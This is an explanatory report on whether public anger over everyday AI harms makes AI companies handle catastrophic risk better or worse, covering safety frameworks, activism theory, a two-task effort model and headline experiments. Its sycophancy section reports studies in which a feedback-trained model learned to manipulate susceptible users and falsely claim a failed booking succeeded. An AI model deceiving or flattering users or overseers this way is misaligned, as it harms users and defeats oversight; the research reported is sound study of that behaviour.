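# Does public backlash over everyday AI harms make AI companies safer against catastrophe?

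## Everyday harms, catastrophic risks and the ways the public can press an AI company

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sell artificial intelligence systems that write text, make pictures, produce software and hold conversations. Since late 2022 they have faced complaints from users, parents, artists and the neighbours of their data centres. In that time, many have also written rules for a larger danger, that an AI system might help someone kill large numbers of people or might escape human control. It is unclear whether the complaints have influenced how companies handle that danger.

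An everyday harm is harm that AI products already cause to identifiable people or places. For example, a teenager uses an image generator to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, or a household pays more for electricity after a data centre opens nearby. A catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. A model might guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or it might copy itself to computers its makers don't control and keep running with nobody able to stop it.

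The evidence for everyday harms is much stronger than the evidence for catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, treats scams, blackmail and sexual deepfakes as well documented, though there is little systematic data on how common they are. For loss of control, the experts had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, and they judged that the systems of late 2025 were not yet capable of causing it. That judgement is now a year old, and by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up.

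California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The threshold is low compared with "mass death", since 51 serious injuries would meet it, but the single-incident rule excludes many harms. A hundred separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot would not count, however clear the link. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With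 a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasts the law's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns."

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales describes how smaller harms from AI could combine into a catastrophe. AI causes several harms at once, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentrated wealth, and each makes the others worse until together they destroy humanity's long-term prospects. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and he assumes that change stays slow enough for people to follow. If he is right, some work on everyday harms is also work on catastrophic risk.

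### Flattery and deception

A more specific overlap is in how developers train models. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. It causes everyday harm when, for example, a chatbot applauds a distressed person's plan to stop taking her medication. A standard worry about catastrophic risk is that a model will give its overseers a pleasing but false account of its own work. Both problems could come from training on approval. People rate a model's answers or click a thumbs-up, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. Developers can't tell from the score whether an answer was good or only pleasing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names thumbs-up data as one likely reason why a ChatGPT update that April made the model more sycophantic.

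Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small model that already had safety training and trained it over several rounds on the approval of users played by other models. When users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing, the model learned to lie and say the booking had gone through. In another run, only 2% of users were open to manipulation, and the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed nothing unusual after the training.

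The booking result matters most here because the model hid a failure from the user grading it, which is roughly what people fear a deceptive model would do to its overseers. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed their feedback to be exploitable.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from general text and example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. If flattery comes mainly from the text that developers select, then changing that text might remove the flattery without affecting deception that a model learns from rewards. This finding and that of Williams and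 colleagues can both be true, because Yang and colleagues studied models that learned from fixed sets of ranked answers, while Williams and colleagues ran repeated rounds with users whom the model could influence.

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, found that current tools for looking inside a model could not separate sycophancy from deliberate scheming in tests for faked good behaviour. Flattery and some kinds of deception plausibly share a cause, but a company that fixes flattery may not have made its models honest.

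### What companies do about catastrophic risk

Catastrophic-risk practice covers everything a company does about catastrophic risk, including security against model theft. Much of it depends on dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could, for example, help a beginner grow a pathogen or break into a protected network. The results are often hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high.

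A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The rules are mostly conditional. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company must add stronger security and filters. Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, most frameworks deal with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Only a minority address child sexual exploitation or large-scale discrimination, and sexual deepfakes get little emphasis. There are exceptions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, singles out Nvidia and Cohere for stressing risks in particular domains. But when a parent or an artist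 complains about AI, the complaint is usually about something the frameworks don't cover.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's first framework contained one, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but the company has since dropped it. The version of OpenAI's framework summarised in the *International AI Safety Report* requires the company to halt further development at the highest risk level until safeguards meet a set standard.

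In outside testing, people who don't work for the company examine its models. Until recently, these testers often saw only the finished model shortly before release, according to the testing organisation Apollo Research in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). That is too late to catch problems that start while the company is using the model internally. Companies can also restrict what testers disclose. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

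### Who can press a company, and how

Backlash is public complaint that hurts a company or threatens to. People can put this pressure on a company in several ways, but not everyone has equal access to them.

| Channel | Consumers and parents | Creators | Local communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users leaving | Cancel or switch to a rival | Stop using the product, refuse to license work | Weak: residents may not be customers |
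| Lawsuits | Injury, death, privacy | Copyright, use of a voice or face | Land use, noise, pollution |
| App stores and advertisers | Complain to the store or the brand | Complain, often through publishers or unions | Rarely relevant |
| Staff | Indirect, through shame or persuasion | Indirect | Indirect |
| Investors | Indirect, through lost sales or legal bills | Indirect, through legal bills | Indirect, through delayed construction |
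| Voters | National and state elections | The same, plus organised lobbying | Strongest in local elections |
| Regulators | Consumer-protection agencies | Copyright authorities | Planning boards, utility commissions |

Losing users hurts a company quickly, but users leave only over problems they notice, and they won't notice a skipped test for bioweapons risk if they have never heard of it. Staff are much better placed to object because they may know the test was skipped, but the public can influence staff only by persuading or embarrassing them.

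Local communities, unlike the other groups, have a say over land and power lines. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* cites a May 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Companies have responded with concessions, such as offering to cover increases in electricity rates. These offers don't affect how a company tests its models. Blocking a data centre might delay the computing power for a more dangerous model, but few neighbours object for that reason.

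Law has the widest reach of any channel for public pressure, because legislators who are angry about deepfakes can also write rules about testing AI models for weapons risks in the same session. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicts that public anger will lead to regulation, as it did with cars, television and the internet. That history is a reason to expect new laws, but it is much weaker evidence that those laws will address catastrophic risks.

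### Four possible answers

Pressure over everyday harms might also improve how a company handles catastrophic risks, an effect called carry-over. After a scandal, a company may hire more testers or give its safety staff the power to stop a launch, and both can then be used to address larger dangers. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception, along with personality, as grounds for blocking a release.

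The pressure might instead draw money, staff, attention or political will away from catastrophic risk, an effect called crowding out. Engineers building age checks have less time to protect the model from theft, and a legislature may be willing to take up only one AI bill a year.

Backlash over everyday harms may also have little effect on catastrophic risk. If one team handles deepfakes and another handles bioweapons tests, with separate budgets and rules, public anger about deepfakes may not affect the bioweapons work.

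Finally, the public could weaken safeguards directly, because users dislike them. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some innocent ones. When Anthropic brought back its Claude Fable 5 model in mid-2026 with cautious new safeguards, some routine coding requests went to a less capable model, and Platformer collected the mockery that followed from programmers. These customers can press a company in the same way worried parents can, but for looser safeguards. Mockery alone doesn't show that a company gave in.

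More than one of these answers can be true. A lawsuit, for example, could lead a company to accept outside testing but also use up its security budget.

### Why cause is hard to show

Ideally, researchers would compare a company under public pressure with the same company without it, but nobody can observe both. The next best option is to compare different companies. However, there are few of them and they copy each other, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent companies would. Anthropic says, for example, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months.

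Complaints and safeguards can both increase as models become more capable, even if neither influences the other. A more capable model attracts more users, who run into more everyday harms and complain more. It is also more dangerous, so its maker adds safeguards.

Competition can weaken safeguards. An executive explained the end of Anthropic's pause pledge by saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's own announcement also cited inconclusive tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. Neither explanation mentions complaints about everyday harms, which is slight evidence that they didn't play a large part, though companies choose which reasons to publish.

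The effect of public anger is also hard to separate from other pressures that act at the same time. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would examine its work from within. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised such access in September to match a pledge by Anthropic, while OpenAI itself pointed to commitments it had made under an accord with the White House. The size of the improvement is also in doubt, because NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Crediting public anger for the programme would require evidence that it added something to Anthropic's example, Altman's promise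 and the White House accord.

Dates can at least rule some explanations out, since a safeguard that came before a complaint was not a response to it.

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic writes its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI withdraws the ChatGPT update that flattered users.
- **September 29, 2025:** Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.
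- **February 24, 2026:** Anthropic replaces its framework and drops the pause commitment.
- **January to March 2026:** Local opposition delays or blocks at least 75 US data-centre projects, by a count that Platformer cites.
- **September 2026:** Other major developers back Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.
- **November 16, 2026:** OpenAI announces its agreements with four outside assessors.

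## Theory: when pressure over one problem raises or lowers effort on another

Most theories about public pressure on companies grew out of campaigns over oil, beer, packaging and toxic waste. They explain fairly well why a company gives in to a complaint, but whether the company then works harder on a different problem depends on how it divides its effort and how the public divides its attention.

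### Bargaining with a company directly

Activists who want a company to change can seek a new law, go to court, or pressure the company directly. The title of Baron's *Private Politics* (2003) refers to conflicts that the parties fight and settle without relying on legislators or judges. Private politics includes boycotts and bad press but not lawsuits or new laws, although the threat of a lawsuit or law often affects the bargaining.

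Baron and Diermeier (2007) modeled this formally in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*. An activist makes a demand, promises a reward if the firm agrees and threatens harm if it refuses. The firm concedes if conceding costs no more than the reward and the harm combined. Suppose a chatbot company would lose $30 million by closing a companion feature to teenagers. A campaign would do $20 million of damage, and praise from the campaigners would be worth $12 million. The company would concede, because the damage avoided and the praise gained total $32 million. If the campaign could do only $10 million of damage, the total would be $22 million, and the company would keep the feature open to teenagers.

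Activists in the model look for an issue with strong public support and a target that is likely to give in. They also ask more of a firm whose practices are already good. This gives firms a reason to look tough. Baron and Diermeier show that it also makes voluntary improvement risky, because an activist may treat the improvement as a new starting point and demand more. The problem eases if the activist can credibly promise to stop or has other firms to target. With several possible targets, each firm may try to do a little better than the next so that the campaign targets another firm, and the whole industry improves.

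BP's experience fits the idea that good practice attracts demands. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) recounts that in the late 1990s the oil company presented itself as environmentally responsible and promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 10%. Greenpeace praised it, and when BP later sought to drill in an Arctic wildlife refuge, campaigners held it to that image. BP left the group lobbying for the drilling in 2002. An AI company that advertises its caution gives critics a similar way to pressure it.

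Activists also need a story that people grasp at once, and the harms that make the best stories aren't always the most serious. In 1995 Greenpeace occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform that Shell UK planned to sink at sea. German drivers boycotted Shell, sales fell by 20 to 30%, and Shell gave in. An article in *Nature* then concluded that sinking the platform would probably have done minimal damage, and Greenpeace apologised for estimating that there was 50 times as much oil sludge on board as Shell had estimated. Robert Sangeorge of the Worldwide Fund for Nature called the affair "a circus sideshow that distracted from the big environmental issues affecting the world".

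That is a complaint about crowding out, but it is one man's judgement, and Baron gives no evidence that Shell or Greenpeace did less about anything else. By 2001 Shell had also left an industry lobby that dismissed climate change, but this is weak evidence that pressure over Brent Spar carried over to climate, because BP left the same lobby without having faced a similar backlash.

### Which campaigns win, and what they win

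In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew a lot of media attention. Attention had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had already fallen.

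Lost sales seem to matter less than one would expect. Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* describes King's analysis of consumer purchases, which found that people who believed they had joined a boycott bought no differently from people who hadn't supported it. Investors reacted more. According to the Kellogg School of Management, targeted firms' share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if it lasted. Baron lists other studies with mixed results. Several found falls, one found no significant effect, and one found that the market value of 54 targeted firms rose. King's sample leaves out boycotts that no major newspaper covered, and those probably failed more often.

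Even a well-publicised boycott may be less effective when there are many others. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King wondered whether the growing number of controversies was weakening the effect of each, and suggested that some companies might do better to wait. AI companies now face simultaneous complaints about deepfakes, copyright, teenagers' mental health and electricity, so they may be tempted to wait.

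A company that fears mainly for its reputation can try to repair it without fixing what people complained about. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, argue that boycotted firms often publicise good works unrelated to the complaint, as when Walmart donates to communities after protests against its new stores. They tested this by counting the good works that firms announced in press releases during the six months after a boycott. By this logic, an AI company criticised for harming teenagers might announce a programme against engineered pandemics, or give laptops to schools. Because the study counted announcements, it can't show whether such a programme would be serious or token.

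Pressure over one problem could have a more lasting benefit for others if it changes how a company is run. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009. It proposes that firms under repeated attack adopt defensive measures, such as a board committee on social responsibility, and become more receptive to later challenges. The members of a committee set up over one complaint can take up another. For example, members of an AI company's board committee on child safety might start asking about weapons tests, if they know enough to do so.

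Pressure from confrontational activists can also make companies more willing to work with cooperative ones. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, participants in an online experiment played firms that faced one activist of each kind. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more the firms offered to work with the cooperative one. The paper gives the example of the office-supply chain Staples, where pressure from the environmental group RAN made Greenpeace a more appealing partner. Public anger over chatbots' effects on children could likewise make an AI company more willing to work with outside safety researchers. But Greenpeace and RAN wanted similar things from Staples, whereas parents who want age checks may not be satisfied by a better test for bioweapons risk. If they aren't, the company gains little by offering one.

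According to *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism*, private politics has limits because some firms are too hard for activists to move, and those firms simply maximise profit.

### Acting early to keep the law away

Companies often make changes voluntarily in the hope of avoiding a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains when this works. Consumers who want regulation have to organise, lobby and follow a bill through, which takes money and time. If a firm makes some of the improvement voluntarily, consumers have less to gain from a law and may decide it is no longer worth pursuing.

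Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to consumers and getting it passed would cost them $40 million. If a firm voluntarily delivers $65 million of the benefit, the law would add only $35 million, so consumers don't campaign for it. They get a smaller improvement than the law would have brought. If getting the law passed cost only $10 million, the firm would have to deliver more than $90 million of the benefit to prevent it.

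Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups to measure how likely regulation was. Firms cut their releases where membership rose. This supports the theory, though conservation groups may also grow in places where firms have other reasons to pollute less.

An AI company's response to the threat of regulation depends heavily on how broad the expected law is, as well as how strong the threat is. A company that expects a bill on chatbots and children has reason to add parental controls, but securing its models against theft would not help it with that bill. If it expects a single broad law on AI, it has reason to improve on every point the law might cover.

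### A company with two tasks

None of this shows what happens to effort on a problem outside the dispute. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom studied a similar difficulty among employees with several duties. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Because the tests measure only basic skills, the teacher may neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

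Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that how strongly to reward the measured task depends on how the two tasks interact. The employer should weaken the reward for test scores if time spent on basic skills makes teaching creative thinking harder, and strengthen it if the two kinds of teaching help each other. In the extreme case, where the teacher has one pool of effort to divide and nobody can measure creative thinking at all, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the test scores are accurate.

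Work on catastrophic risk is much like the unmeasured task. Outsiders can count lawsuits over chatbots and fake nudes of schoolchildren, but not the catastrophes that a company's safety tests prevented.

A simplified version makes the consequences easier to see. It is an illustration built for this question, and not a model that Holmstrom and Milgrom published. A company chooses how much effort to put into everyday harms (e1) and catastrophic risk (e2). Each unit of effort earns a reward, r1 or r2, in the form of better press, fewer lawsuits, happier staff or less risk of a harsh law. The company picks e1 and e2 to maximise

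r1·e1 + r2·e2 − ½(e1² + e2²) − k·e1·e2

The first two terms are the rewards, and the third is the ordinary cost of effort, which rises faster the more the company does. The last term is how the tasks interact. If k is positive, the tasks compete, so work on one raises the cost of the other. If k is negative, they share tools and staff, so work on one lowers the cost of the other. The size of k must be below 1 for the problem to have a sensible solution.

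The company adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. For everyday harms this gives e1 = r1 − k·e2, and for catastrophic risk e2 = r2 − k·e1. Putting the first equation into the second gives

e2 = (r2 − k·r1) / (1 − k²)

In this example, public anger raises r1 from 1 to 1.5. The table shows effort on catastrophic risk before the change, after it, and when the anger also raises r2 from 1 to 1.3.

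| How the tasks interact | Before: r1 = 1, r2 = 1 | Anger raises r1 to 1.5 | Anger also raises r2 to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| They are independent (k = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| They share tools and staff (k = −0.5) | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.73 |

When the tasks compete and only r1 rises, effort on catastrophic risk halves, although nobody at the company cares less about it. When the tasks share tools and staff, that effort grows by a sixth. e2 rises only if the increase in r2 is greater than k times the increase in r1. With k at 0.5, a rise of 0.5 in r1 must therefore raise r2 by more than 0.25. Even when the tasks share tools and staff, with k at −0.5, e2 falls if the anger behind the same rise in r1 lowers r2 by more than 0.25, for example because politicians lose interest in catastrophic risk.

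The effect of public anger about everyday harms on work to prevent catastrophe therefore depends on whether that work competes with work on everyday harms inside the company, and on whether the anger also raises the reward for it.

The answer to the first question probably differs from task to task. A filter that screens conversations for talk of suicide and one that screens for help with pathogens can use much of the same software, so k may be negative for that pair. Age checks and protection against model theft have little in common except that both need good engineers. The answer also depends on the period considered. In the week before a launch, a company has a fixed number of people who can test the model, and an urgent complaint takes some of them away. Over two years, it can hire more. A scandal might therefore reduce catastrophic-risk work at first but leave it unharmed, or better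 staffed, later.

Managers have some control over this. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put easy-to-measure tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that strong rewards for the first don't pull effort away from the second. In an AI company, that would mean a separate catastrophic-risk team that nobody can reassign when a scandal breaks. But separate teams learn less from each other, and the company loses some of the gain it would get where k is negative.

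The illustration assumes that all effort is genuine, though some may be for show, and that the company acts as one decision-maker. It also assumes that nobody works without a reward, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work and will do a certain amount for a fixed wage. Many AI researchers care about catastrophic risk whatever the public thinks, so effort on it may fall less than it does in the illustration.

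### Does worry run out?

How much AI companies gain from working on catastrophic risk depends partly on how much the public and politicians care about that risk. According to several theories, people can care about only so much at once.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. In the political scientist Matthew Cahn's summary, experts first recognise a problem, and then a crisis brings it to the public, who are eager to solve it. Support softens as people realise what a solution would cost. Interest then declines, and the issue ends in "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared the cycle with changes in how government was organised, and found that these changes peaked when public concern was greatest or immediately afterwards. If AI follows this pattern, anger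 about everyday harms would open a short period in which governments build institutions. Governments would have to adopt rules on catastrophic risk during that period, and an agency created then could keep working after the public had lost interest.

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that pushes a problem up the agenda. A teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot can be one. For catastrophic risk, the focusing event would be the very catastrophe that everybody wants to prevent. People seeking action on that risk therefore have to rely on near misses, or on everyday scandals that they can present as symptoms of a larger problem. Whether legislators accept that interpretation depends partly on who reaches them first with a drafted bill.

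In a paper on climate change, the psychologist Weber (2006) reviews evidence that people have a "finite pool of worry". In one experiment, Argentine farmers planning a season rated their worry about politics, weather, costs and crop prices from 0 to 10, then repeated the exercise with a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about weather rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Within each round, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about weather (correlations of about −0.5).

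Weber also describes a "single action bias", in which people worried about a risk tend to take one step against it and then stop, perhaps because that step eases their worry. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an x-ray often stop looking for others. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or sign up for crop insurance, though this is weaker evidence because they may have had less need of insurance. A legislature could likewise pass a law on deepfakes and consider AI dealt with.

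The contrary view is that worries about AI reinforce each other. Someone who learns that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager learns that its maker released a product it couldn't control, and so has reason to doubt the maker's assurances about weapons too. On this view, people compete for money and legislative time, but learning about one AI danger rarely makes someone less afraid of another. Researchers have tested parts of this disagreement in survey experiments.

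The farmers' case is a poor guide on this point. Bad weather and bad government in Argentina have different causes and remedies, while the same few companies are responsible for both everyday and catastrophic risks from AI. If people have a finite pool of worry, concern about AI might well compete with concern about inflation or immigration and still leave room for several worries about AI. Legislators' time is more clearly limited than the public's capacity for worry.

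Association can also do damage. If officials connect "AI safety" with disputes over bias in which they took the other side, they may refuse to listen to anyone who uses the term, including people who want to talk about bioweapons. In the two-task illustration, anger about everyday harms would then lower r2. This effect doesn't depend on a shortage of attention, and more attention would make it worse.

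### Stigma against the whole industry

Public anger might also slow AI as a whole, which would make the division of effort inside companies matter less. One argument for this, made in 2023, is based on how people treat things they consider evil. Lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would each outrage a different part of the public. That outrage could grow into a moral stigma against AI research itself, because films and novels have already made the fear of thinking machines familiar.

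The stigma would then spread to everyone who deals with the industry. Researchers who dislike being shunned would move to other kinds of computing. Investors would avoid AI as some already avoid tobacco and weapons, and suppliers of chips, offices and legal services would withdraw. International rules would become easier to agree on and enforce, because ordinary people would report violations. These changes could delay the most dangerous systems even if no company improved its safety tests.

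Baron and Diermeier's model contains a milder version of the same mechanism. Activists prefer threats of harm partly because threats lower an industry's profits and so discourage investment in it, whereas rewards for good behaviour can attract investment.

One weakness of the argument is that the researchers most sensitive to stigma may also be the most likely to object to an unsafe launch. If they left, a company's progress could slow while its safety practices got worse. Stigma in one country might also push the work to another, so the argument requires a global backlash. Local opposition now delays data centres in the United States, but money and talent have kept flowing into AI since 2023. That continued flow is only weak evidence against the argument, which allowed two decades for the stigma to develop.

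### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries regulated themselves after disasters, with different results. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Later that decade the American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join, promising to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes.

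In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical firms, using the toxic releases that plants had to report to the federal government. Members did not improve faster than the others and, if anything, improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work. However, they measured routine pollution, and the programme might have made another Bhopal less likely without those figures showing it.

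This result is consistent with that of Maxwell and colleagues, who also studied toxic releases. Firms cut pollution when the threat of regulation grew, but joining a programme without penalties did not make them cut it faster, so outside pressure seems to have had more effect than a promise to do so.

The nuclear industry built a stronger system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies' plants, regularly inspect and grade each plant. The institute shows chief executives how their plants compare with their peers', and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

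Peer pressure was not always enough. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute pressed for improvements for years with little success. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Unplanned reactor shutdowns across the industry fell steeply in the two decades after Three Mile Island. The regulator had also tightened its own rules and operators had gained experience, so the decline can't all be credited to the institute.

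The nuclear programme had outside inspectors, grades that executives cared about and a regulator that could close a plant, all of which Responsible Care lacked in its early years. Nuclear companies also knew that another meltdown anywhere could end the whole industry, so each had a strong interest in the others' safety. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*.

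Most AI safety frameworks look more like early Responsible Care, since each company writes its own rules and largely judges its own compliance. The outside assessors that OpenAI accepted in November 2026 are a step towards the nuclear model, but they cannot shut anything down. The nuclear model would also be harder for AI companies to copy, because they compete for the same customers and a tester borrowed from a competitor would see what they most want to hide. American utilities in the 1980s mostly served separate territories, so they lost nothing by showing each other how they ran their reactors.

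The histories of Bhopal and Three Mile Island are not direct evidence on whether pressure over one problem carries over to effort on another. Those accidents made people afraid of the same disasters that the new programmes were meant to prevent, whereas most of the anger at AI companies is about something other than catastrophe.

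## Experiments and surveys on how people divide their concern

The debate over whether worries about AI compete predates ChatGPT but became prominent after its release in late 2022. It has mostly been about whether fear of extinction makes people neglect everyday harms, rather than the reverse. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Leading scientists and chief executives signed it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued in response that talk of a rogue superintelligence could do harm by distracting regulators, the public and researchers from problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation. People and institutions have limited attention, and people copy each other in choosing what to attend to, so one dramatic subject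 can crowd out others.

People with little else in common made similar complaints that autumn, including Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. Tests of their claim are relevant here too, because if attention to one danger from AI does come at the expense of another, outrage over deepfakes could also draw attention away from catastrophe.

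### What happened to attention in 2023

Events in the months after the statement gave the distraction argument only limited support. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Funders also stayed interested. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, following a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years.

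Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits the argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and equality. The organisers said this was because other international talks and each country's own politics were better places to deal with present harms.

One model used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to make a rough estimate of how searches for 14 topics, people and organisations changed when interest in extinction risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), allowing for interest in AI generally. Most changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, but searches for copyright fell by 0.3. The fall in copyright searches is the best sign in the data that extinction risk distracts people from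 everyday harms, since the unlicensed use of artists' work is one of the main ones. However, the model assumes that no outside event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

All this evidence has the same weakness. Every kind of attention to AI grew in 2023, so attention to present harms could have grown and still grown less than it would have without the extinction debate.

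### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) by randomly assigning what each participant read. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

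In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

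The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few would appear to be confirmed by chance, so they corrected their results for this. Effects marked "Clear" passed the usual 5% threshold after the correction.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28 on a 5-point scale (clear) | – | +0.25 on a 5-point scale (clear); +0.31 on a 10-point scale (not clear) |
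| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18 on a 5-point scale (clear) | – | +0.12 on a 5-point scale; +0.14 on a 10-point scale (neither clear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | – | +0.36 on a 10-point scale (not clear) | +0.07 on a 10-point scale (not clear) |
| Impact of immediate harms | – | −0.42 on a 10-point scale (just missed the threshold) | +0.11 on a 10-point scale (not clear) |

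Reading the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In February, it also made them think AI was more capable of causing those harms, though that effect was smaller and no longer clear in June.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed the significance threshold, with a corrected p-value of 0.051. In June the same rating rose slightly. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points for the June estimate, so a fall as large as May's would probably have shown up. But the June participants were all American, while half of those in May were British, so a distraction effect among British readers remains possible.

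People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd, since an event that threatens humanity's survival should matter far more than biased software. Some respondents may not have taken the existential outcomes literally, or may have scored anything serious near the top of the scale. If so, the impact rating is a poor measure of how people compare the two, and it was the only rating that showed a possible distraction effect.

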